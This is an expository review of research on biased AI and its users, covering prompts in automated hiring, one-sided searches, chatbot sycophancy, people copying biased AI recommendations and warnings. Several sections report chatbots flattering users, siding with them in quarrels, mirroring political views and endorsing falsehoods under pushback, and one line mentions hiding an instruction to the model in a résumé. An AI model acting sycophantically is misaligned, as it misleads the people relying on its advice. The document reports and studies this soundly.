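Only the person who writes the prompt can use it to correct for bias. When an employer uses a model to screen applications, the employer or its software supplier writes the prompt, and the applicant is not part of the conversation. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a prompt typical of how this might work. They told the model that it was a recruiter at a Tokyo company, gave it the job title, the candidate's name and the work history, and asked for four scores. A real applicant would have supplied only the name and the work history. She would not know which model had scored her, what instructions it had received or how it would have scored the same résumé under a man's name.

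A job applicant can change what she sends. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a study in which 19% of job applicants changed their names on applications, mainly because they worried about discrimination. But she has to guess which details count against her, and a college or hobby can still reveal what a changed name hides. She could also hide an instruction to the model in her résumé, but that would be an attempt to favor herself rather than remove the bias, and the employer might reject her for it.

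In many other decisions, as with the reference letter, the person who writes the prompt is usually not the one the bias harms. Tamkin and colleagues' 70 questions included rental applications, mortgages, parole and organ transplants, and in none of them does the person whose future is at stake write the prompt.

Outside checks can protect people who have no access to the prompt. New York City, for example, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. But Karvonen and Marks' results suggest that a tool could pass an audit that uses short, simple prompts and still discriminate in practice. To find out how a tool treats real applicants, auditors would need to test it with the employer's full prompt, including the company description and the rules about how many people to accept, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

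## How the wording of a question slants the answer

Users can add bias through their prompts as well as remove it. Someone who asks a chatbot why coffee is bad for her will get a list of reasons. Even if every reason is accurate and the chatbot has no bias, the list can still mislead her about coffee.

### Narrow searches

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this problem with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search query to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis scored each query from 1 (more about risks) to 7 (more about benefits). People who thought the food or drink was healthier tended to write queries that were more about its benefits, with a correlation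 of 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm what they already believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result.

In another study, 674 people typed a query about a food of their choice into what they thought was a new search engine. Whatever they typed, it showed them Google's top ten results for either the food's "health benefits" or its "health risks". Afterwards, people shown the benefits rated their food 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.62 among people shown the risks. The two groups found their results equally useful and relevant, so they apparently didn't notice that the other half of the evidence was missing.

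Such differences can affect what people do. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then choose an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated version was chosen by 52% of those who searched for benefits and 36% of those who searched for risks.

Chatbots had a similar effect. The researchers showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to one-sided queries about caffeine, gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The answers also mentioned the other side (the one on caffeine's benefits warned of insomnia), but people's beliefs still differed depending on which query had been asked. For nuclear energy, the gap between people who read answers to the "good" and "bad" queries was 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.39 in a similar experiment with Google, possibly because ChatGPT mentioned the other side. For crime rates, however,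 the gap was larger with ChatGPT (0.53) than with Google (0.29).

The largest of these effects come from experiments that assigned people a one-sided query, but most real queries are not one-sided. Of the 73 most common caffeine queries on Google, 26% were one-sided. When Leung and Urminsky let people word their own caffeine searches, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. When everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the same initial difference predicted a 0.55-point difference. People's own wording therefore helped preserve their beliefs, but most of the persistence had other causes.

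In a small study of 130 people, those who ran a second search held on to their earlier beliefs at least as firmly as those who ran only one. It was more effective to ask people, before they searched, how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query. This roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Leung and Urminsky then changed the tool itself, in an experiment where 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Without telling participants, they instructed one version of the chatbot to give the most relevant answer and the other to give a balanced answer with pros and cons, both in about 250 words. People who got the balanced version had a more favorable view of ageing minds afterward (3.98 against 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The experiment showed that people will take in a broader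 answer than the one they asked for, but it didn't test whether their new view was more accurate.

This result partly supports the adaptation claim, because any user can type "give me the pros and cons". In one of the researchers' surveys, 84% of 101 people also said they were interested in a "Search Broadly" button for Google, according to the British Psychological Society. Many of them might not press it, though, since few people in the food study realised that their queries were one-sided.

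### Searching to check a false story

People who suspect a news story is false often search for it online, as many media literacy guides recommend. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, 3,006 Americans judged popular articles within two days of publication, and six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 30% to 36%.

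In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. Searching still increased belief in the same articles when the experiment was repeated three to six months later, after fact-checks had had time to appear.

The words people typed explain part of this. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded their searches and Google's results. When someone pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, Google returned at least one unreliable news source 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries.

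One article warned that lockdowns and vaccine mandates could lead to an "engineered famine". No queries that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable source, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets are unlikely to use that phrase, so searching for it mostly finds sites that share the article's view, which readers can easily mistake for independent confirmation.

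But only about 9% of queries were copied headlines or addresses. At the rates above, these would account for roughly a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable source. The rest used other wording, sometimes including a distinctive phrase from the article. People with lower digital literacy were somewhat more likely to copy the headline or address.

When at least a tenth of the links in people's search results came from unreliable news sites, which could mean just one link, they were more likely to believe the false story than people who didn't search. Those who saw only very reliable sources were about as likely to believe it as people who didn't search. This comparison can't prove that the results caused the beliefs, because the results depended on what each person typed.

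Searching also increased belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. So a habit of searching is not harmful overall, especially as most of the news people read is true. But in the first experiment, searching increased belief in true and false stories by similar amounts, so people became more trusting without becoming much better at telling the two apart. Looking up the website that published the story, as in lateral reading, might work better than searching for the story in its own words, although these experiments did not compare the two.

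### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can respond to the opinion behind a question as well as to its words. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts what she wrote but tells her what she probably wanted to hear. Models learn this habit partly because developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement.

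Cheng and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models. When users asked for advice or described harmful or dishonest acts, the models approved of what the users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Reddit voters may be harsher than most people, but the finding held up when the researchers used other human judges.

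Rewording a request can reduce sycophancy. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. A user could do the same by replacing "I was right to skip the wedding" with "Was it right to skip the wedding?" *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"; Lee, 2026) reports that in a simulation by Georgia Tech researchers, an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But a user who is good at prompting can just as easily get a chatbot to support a bad decision, and may do so unintentionally by describing a quarrel only from her own side.

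In a long conversation, a chatbot has more of the user's views to agree with. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which storing details about a user made a model more likely to mirror that user's views. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested this on political topics by having another AI model play five characters, from a right-wing populist to a left-wing activist, and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. The characters did not state their ideology, but in 60% to 90% of conversations the chatbot moved towards the character's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different characters.

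These figures probably overstate what happens when someone just asks for information. The researchers told the characters to persuade the chatbot, so its answers may sometimes have changed in response to an argument rather than to signs of what the user wanted to hear. Newer models may also be less sycophantic. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports a study in which repeated pushback got chatbots to endorse obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, but adds that AI companies have since made substantial changes.

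Models don't simply copy a user's biases, either. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models for nine reasoning errors, such as the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). Each model made the same decision twice, once with a neutral description and once with one designed to trigger the error. The researchers turned the difference into a score whose size runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. They measured it with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message that showed biased reasoning.

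The biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051. The models' scores started between 0.34 and 0.44, so the increase was about 5% to 15%. GPT-4o's score did not change, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell by 0.064.

This looks like evidence that users pass their biases on to the model, but the neutral messages suggest otherwise. The total effect is the sum of two parts:

(biased message − no message) = (neutral message − no message) + (biased message − neutral message).

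For Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, a neutral message raised the bias score by 0.086 and the biased content then lowered it by 0.035, leaving a net increase of 0.051. Biased content had this dampening effect in four of the six models whose scores rose, and made no clear difference in the other two. Models were also not especially prone to the particular error that the user had made. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models resist openly biased reasoning. A loaded question may get past that resistance more easily than an obvious error, but they did not test this, and the models they used were well behind those of late 2026.

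### Reactions to an AI that disagrees

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that were either high or low in sycophancy, and the ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. But the questions were about flattery and uncritical agreement, which drew people's attention to them.

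Without such questions, people seem to mistake agreement for good advice. Cheng and her colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers note that participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models just echoed their views.

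In another experiment by Cheng and her colleagues, people read an adviser's reply about an imagined quarrel. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective.

A warning changes what people think of the chatbot more than it changes their conclusions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about their own quarrels. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective, but they were no more willing to apologise or make amends, and felt about as sure that they had been right. The experiment could have missed a small effect on how sure they felt. The alerts about biased search rankings worked better, removing around half of the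 rankings' effect or more. People may find flattery harder to discount because the advice is about themselves.

People's judgements of a chatbot's political bias depend heavily on whether it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views, and others to one that challenged them. Participants preferred the validating chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased.

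Participants who called a chatbot biased were still influenced by it. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot became less extreme and less certain, while those who talked to the validating one became more extreme and more certain. Opinions changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, while the enjoyment came from the validation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found a similar pattern with ranked-choice voting, a subject many people know little about. Biased information had a strong effect on opinions, and a flattering tone had a smaller effect of its own. A chatbot could therefore be friendly and still give both sides.

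Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies than those whose chatbot validated them, but they enjoyed the conversation less and were less keen to return. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one.

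### Telling bias from disagreement

When a user discounts an answer because it looks biased, she may really be discounting it because she disagrees. A simple model shows how the two can get mixed up. Place answers and readers on a line from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), with a fair answer at 0, and suppose that

perceived slant = a − k × r,

where *a* is the answer's position and *r* is the reader's. The number *k* measures how far readers use their own opinion as the standard of fairness. At *k* = 0 they see the true slant, and at *k* = 1 they see only the distance from their own view.

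If *k* = 0.5, a value chosen only for ease, a reader at +2 sees a fair answer as leaning left by 1 and an answer that leans right by 1 as neutral. A reader at −2 sees that second answer as leaning right by 2. If the reader at +2 got the fair answer and told the chatbot to be less biased, she would be satisfied only once it leaned right, and a sycophantic chatbot would lean right without being asked.

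The experiments by Rathje and his colleagues suggest that *k* is well above zero. But it is probably below 1, since even Democrats saw a lean to the left in the survey Harrison described. Readers probably respond to both the actual slant and their own disagreement.

Under the model, a survey can also measure slant even if most of its participants misjudge it. In a group split evenly between left and right, the effects of people's own positions cancel out, so the average of their judgements is close to *a*. A person using a chatbot alone has no other judgements to average with her own.

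A user can check whether a chatbot is simply siding with her by also arguing the other side. In the TWiT.tv test, the podcaster Mikah Sargent described a made-up argument to ChatGPT from each person's point of view, to see whether it would side with whoever was asking. He used separate chats and turned off personalisation so that stored information about him would not affect the answers. If a chatbot supports both people in the same quarrel, at least one of the answers is sycophantic, and the user can tell this without knowing what a fair answer would be.

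## Whether people correct for biased AI or take the bias on

A user who suspects that an answer is biased can allow for the bias when judging it, as shoppers do when a sales assistant praises the most expensive coat. This is the discounting step of the adaptation claim, and it can work even when no prompt removes the bias.

### How much to allow for

Suppose a manager scores job candidates out of 100. She has her own estimate of each candidate, and an AI system gives her another. Let w be the weight she gives to the AI's score, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). Let b be the AI's bias, the number of points by which it overrates a certain group, and let b̂ be the number of points she takes off to allow for this. If her own estimates are unbiased, the bias in her final scores is

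w(b − b̂).

If the AI overrates the group by 20 points, and she gives its score a weight of 0.4 and takes off 5 points, the bias she passes on is 0.4 × (20 − 5) = 6 points. It would be 8 points if she took off nothing and zero if she took off exactly 20. If she has read alarming reports about the system and takes off 30, the result is −4, and she underrates the group. If she gets the direction wrong and adds 5 points, the bias is 10 points, which is worse than the 8 she would pass on without correcting.

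She could also just trust the AI less. Halving the weight halves the bias, but it also throws away whatever the AI gets right. Suppose that her own estimates typically miss by 20 points in either direction, while the AI's miss by only 5 on top of its bias. If these random errors are unrelated, her typical error is

√[(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 5² + w²(b − b̂)²].

Her typical error is 20 points if she ignores the AI, 14.6 if she gives it a weight of 0.4 without correcting for its bias, and 12.2 if she also corrects for all of the bias. So the biased advice makes her more accurate even if she never corrects for it, and a sensible person might well keep using it. But her own random errors help some candidates and hurt others, so they cancel out over many candidates. The 8 points of bias always help the same group, and every manager who uses the same system adds to the effect.

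Most experiments measure only how far people move towards biased advice. A small shift could mean that people corrected well for the bias or that they paid little attention to the advice.

### Hiring with a biased assistant

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on hiring. In it, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 jobs, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. Each time, participants saw five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three for interview. Four were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

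Participants did this once without help and three times with a simulated AI that put a green tick or a red cross beside each candidate. One set of recommendations was neutral. Another was moderately biased, either at rates the researchers had measured in three real language models or at the same rates with the groups swapped. A third was severely biased and recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the AI favored the White candidates and how often people chose two of them.

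| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
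| Severe bias for the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People copied moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it 85% to 91% of the time. Severe bias moved people between two-thirds and four-fifths of the way from the choices they made without AI to the choices the AI favored.

These figures probably overstate how much AI influences real hiring. The candidates were about equally good, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the hire and was a reasonable way to break a tie. People might have followed it less if one candidate had been clearly better. Each participant also saw the severe bias only once, and there could be good reasons to recommend two White men for one job. The researchers did not mention bias beforehand, and told participants they wanted to know whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and saved time. The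 experiment therefore shows how people respond when nobody points out the bias, as is usual in an office, rather than how well they correct for a bias they know about.

Wilson and colleagues asked participants how much they had heard or read about employers using AI to hire. The 38% who said a lot were not detectably better at resisting the bias, and neither were people with more hiring experience. But this one question is a crude measure of AI literacy, since someone can read a great deal about these tools without learning how they fail.

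People's opinion of the recommendations mattered more, but its effect depended on the direction of the bias. About 15% of participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. When the severe bias matched a common stereotype, favoring White candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for badly paid ones, these participants' choices shifted by only 4 percentage points on average. When the bias was reversed, they shifted by 49 points. Perhaps these participants recognized a familiar kind of discrimination and overlooked an unfamiliar one. This analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but the result suggests that people can believe they are ignoring an AI's recommendations while being strongly influenced by them.

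Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. In this test, people sort words and faces (or surnames) as fast as they can, and the computer measures whether they are quicker when, for example, White faces share a key with words like "competent". Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Among people who took the test first, the preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs was 13% higher, and the figure for Hispanic candidates was similar. These figures are tentative because, although the order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, none of the comparisons between particular groups was significant. Taking the test first also didn't significantly change how strongly the AI influenced people. The test may reduce stereotyping without helping people resist the AI's influence.

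Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach with German and Turkish candidates. In it, people relied on recommendations less once they noticed the bias, as the adaptation claim predicts.

Expertise may not offer much protection either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI that recommends an answer with a design built around the user's own hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups performed equally well overall, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of errors they made. An employer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this change, and experts were as susceptible to it as novices.

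### Errors that outlast the AI

If people deferred to a biased AI only while using it, they could recover by switching it off. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They invented a disease, Lindsay syndrome, that anyone can learn to diagnose in a few minutes from tissue samples, each shown as a square of 2,500 dark and light cells. Some participants learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and others learned that mostly light cells did. The assisted group saw the AI's diagnosis above each sample. It was correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

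In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the assisted group misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 in the unassisted group. In the second, 199 people recruited online did the same task, and then everyone classified 25 more samples without the AI. The assisted group got 35% of the critical samples wrong while they had the AI's advice. Without it they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% among people who had never had the AI. The assisted group also got worse over the course of the assisted phase, either because they were tired or because they had come to trust the AI.

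In the third experiment, with 197 people, doing the task alone first did not protect participants from the AI's bias. Those who started without the AI got 7% of the critical samples wrong, then 37% once the AI began to advise them. Those who started with the AI got 37% wrong with it and 33% after it was gone, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Most participants in the third experiment (80.7%) said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Noticing that an AI makes mistakes is therefore not enough to stop people from following its bad advice, even when the correct answer is clearly visible. But how often people followed the bad advice varied widely, with a standard deviation as large as the average, so some presumably followed it nearly every time and others hardly at all.

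Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for why the errors persisted. People may have been slow to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The evidence for learning comes from five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. Inattention alone would not push answers in that direction.

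Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students, who might take a diagnosis more seriously. The AI group got 35% of the critical samples wrong with the AI's advice and 26% afterwards, while the control group got 1% wrong in both phases. On the ambiguous samples, 76% of the AI group's answers matched the AI's bias, against 39% of the control group's. The students were only in their first or third year, and the disease was made up, so their medical knowledge couldn't help them.

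The participants had also learned from the AI's correct advice. On all the other samples, they made slightly fewer errors than the control group, both with the AI and afterwards. The task was so easy that there was little room for improvement. But people seem to learn from an AI's correct and incorrect advice in the same way, and the participants got no feedback to help them tell the two apart. Doctors sometimes get such feedback, when a patient comes back or a laboratory result arrives, so the bias may not last as long in a hospital. Recruiters hardly ever find out how the candidates they rejected would have done.

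### Small biases that grow

The AI in these experiments made an obvious mistake. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied less obvious biases in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, with 1,401 participants in all. In one experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people said "sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labeled groups "sad" 65% of the time.

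The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every group sad. If a program can find no other pattern in the answers, it makes the fewest errors by always giving the slightly more common one.

New participants then gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change their minds, which they did in a third of the cases where the two disagreed. More importantly, the first answers they gave, before seeing the program's, shifted toward "sad". These were "sad" 49.9% of the time before participants started working with the program and 61.4% of the time by the last of six rounds. Participants who worked with human partners instead changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements, and their first answers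 did not drift.

The program's reputation accounted for part of this. When Glickman and Sharot passed the program off as another person, people switched to its answer about half as often and ended at 55.3%. The adaptation claim relies on a comparison between AI and a partisan newspaper or a salesman, whose slant people expect. But in this task, at least, people followed the program more readily when they thought it was a machine than a person.

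In a further experiment, people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right, again before seeing the AI's answer. The AI overestimated by about 25 points. People's own estimates rose by about 2 points, or about 8% of the AI's bias, and by about 5 points, or about 20%, in a longer version of the experiment. An accurate AI reduced people's typical error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

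Participants thought the accurate AI had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them equally. This is a serious problem for discounting, because once someone's own judgement has shifted, she can no longer use it to see how far off the AI is. Her own estimates in the formula above are now biased, and taking points off the AI's score doesn't correct them.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results were White men. Participants viewed these pictures for a second and a half at a time, knowing that an AI had made them. Before and after, they chose which of six people in photographs was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after, while a control group that viewed abstract patterns did not change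 significantly. The image-search experiment used wigmakers, a job that hardly anyone could picture. Most people have some idea of what a financial manager looks like, but participants' choices still changed.

Nobody knows how long such changes last. Glickman and Sharot say this needs more research, and Vicente and Matute tested their participants immediately after taking the AI away. The effects might fade overnight, or build up in someone who uses the same system every day.

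### Whether warnings help

Vicente and Matute later tried to prevent people from taking on the AI's bias, as they had in the earlier experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) used the same invented disease and varied what people read about the AI beforehand. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The next two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased, much like the notice under many chatbots. The table shows how often people in these and the earlier experiments got the critical samples wrong. People who had not used the AI got between 1% and 7% wrong.

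| Experiment | What people read about errors | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second | Nothing | 35% | 18% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third | Nothing | 37% | 33% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | Nothing | 35% | 26% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, first | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, second | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
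| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |

The warned groups did better every time, but the evidence is less consistent than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between people who had read "20% wrong" and people who had read no warning, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment, with 198 people, but in the third, with 243, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people afterwards, because the warned group's 15% was not significantly worse than the 6% of people who had never used the AI. But the 15% was not significantly better than the unwarned group's 24% either, so this experiment alone can't show whether the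 warning protected them. The warnings in the first two experiments also didn't change how people classified the ambiguous samples.

People's estimates of the AI's error rate help explain why they need more than a number. In the first experiment, 17% of the recommendations were wrong. The students who had read nothing guessed 22%, which was closer than the guesses of the groups who had been given a figure, but they still made the most errors. People who know only the error rate know how often to be suspicious, but not that the errors all occur in one kind of case and always go the same way. The warnings probably worked by making people look harder at the samples, which helped because anyone who looked could see the right answer.

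Showing people the bias itself may be more useful. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests a visual display of a model's bias in parole decisions and reports in its title that such explanations make decisions fairer.

### Opinions formed while writing

People can't check political opinions the way they can check tissue samples. In two experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about social issues. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports that the attitudes these participants expressed in a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted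 of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that most participants did not realise the suggestions were biased. The research grew out of a project by co-author Maurice Jakesch, who had reported with other colleagues in 2023 that writing about social media with an opinionated language model affected people's views.

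The researchers also told some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team because both have worked against misinformation.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* suggests that people may take on the bias because accepting a suggestion means writing the biased view themselves, and psychologists have long known that stating a view can change what a person believes. Consistent with this, the suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, and they affected people of all political leanings. This would also explain why a warning afterwards came too late, since participants had already put the argument in their own essays. However, participants took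 the survey right after writing one short essay, so the change in their views may not last once they discuss the topic with family.

Other warnings have worked better, including the alerts about biased search rankings and the warnings in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. People who saw the search alerts could scroll down to pages that favored the other candidate, and people who were told that ChatGPT was biased against their own party had a motive to resist it. People writing with autocomplete aren't shown the other side's case and have no particular reason to feel attacked. These differences might explain the results, but no experiment has compared the three situations directly.

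Resisting a chatbot out of party loyalty is also different from correcting for its bias. A Republican who hears that a chatbot is biased against Republicans may reject its accurate statements along with its slanted ones. If the chatbot is neutral, its bias b is zero, and any correction she makes will bias her conclusions. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which Gaba and colleagues attached a bias warning to a fair model, and people became less likely to trust it.

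### When people stop listening

People sometimes stop relying on an automated aid after seeing it make a mistake. This reaction, called algorithm aversion, is the best evidence against the idea that people follow machines blindly. Dietvorst and colleagues studied it, and Vicente and Matute mention it as a risk of giving people a bad first impression of an AI. In the formula, the weight w drops towards zero, and the bias disappears with it.

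Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the person is without help. In the experiments on Lindsay syndrome, people could do the task almost perfectly on their own, so they would have lost nothing by ignoring the AI. But if the manager in the earlier example ignored it, her typical error would rise from 14.6 points to 20, although the errors would no longer favor one group.

The timing of the AI's mistakes may partly explain why algorithm aversion appeared so weakly in the experiments on inherited bias, where most people noticed mistakes and many kept following the advice. Vicente and Matute kept the misleading samples out of the first few trials so that people would develop some trust in the AI. They cite other studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed it less. If the AI had been wrong about the first sample, fewer people might have inherited its bias. But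 chatbots are likely to make a good first impression, since they answer most simple questions well.

Algorithm aversion also depends on people seeing errors, so it offers little protection against a bias they don't notice. It can be misplaced, too, since a user who catches a chatbot getting a museum's opening hours wrong may trust it less about everything, including politics, where its answers might be fair.

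Many people in these experiments did stick with their own judgment. Participants in the face experiment kept their own answer in two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, and people classifying tissue samples rejected the bad advice more often than they took it. Regular users might do better, since the participants were doing an unfamiliar task with no feedback and little at stake. But regular users also have habits, deadlines and longer exposure to the bias, and in several of these experiments people became more biased as the session went on.

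### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions with students or paid online volunteers, and most of it from simulated AI systems whose bias the researchers had designed. Studies of people at work are scarce, but a few show that what people learn from an AI can carry over into their own decisions. Vicente and colleagues describe research by Shin and others on the records of professional Go games. After the program AlphaGo played at a superhuman level, human players made better and more original moves on their own. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The researchers believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them.

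*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of human forecasters with those of language models. Their patterns of bias were very similar before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87, but afterwards the correlation was −0.28. If forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases, the patterns should have stayed similar. But the forecasting questions may also have changed in ways that affected the pattern, so the drop in correlation is not good evidence that people resisted the bias.

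The similarity before ChatGPT is perhaps more important, because the forecasters could not have got their biases from it. The paper's explanation is that the models learned from the same news and public debate that had shaped the forecasters. When a user already shares the AI's bias, the formula needs another term for her own:

(1 − w) × (her own bias) + w(b − b̂).

If a user and the AI both overrate a group by 20 points, and she takes 5 points off the AI's score and gives it a weight of 0.4, her final score is still 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 18 points too high. It would be 20 points too high if she ignored the AI. She would need to correct her own judgement as well to do much better, and the AI's agreement gives her no reason to do so.

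## What practice and teaching change

Most people in these experiments used an unfamiliar AI system for a single session. The adaptation claim is that people who use chatbots for months or years will get better at handling bias, through experience or lessons. But as with search engines, people could get better at telling a chatbot what they want and rewording the request when the answer falls short, without getting better at judging its answers.

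### Six months with Claude

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used about a million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with more recent users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Because experienced users might have been asking for easier things, the study also compared people within narrow kinds of task, such as analysing a particular company's finances, and the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when the study also allowed for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal reasons.

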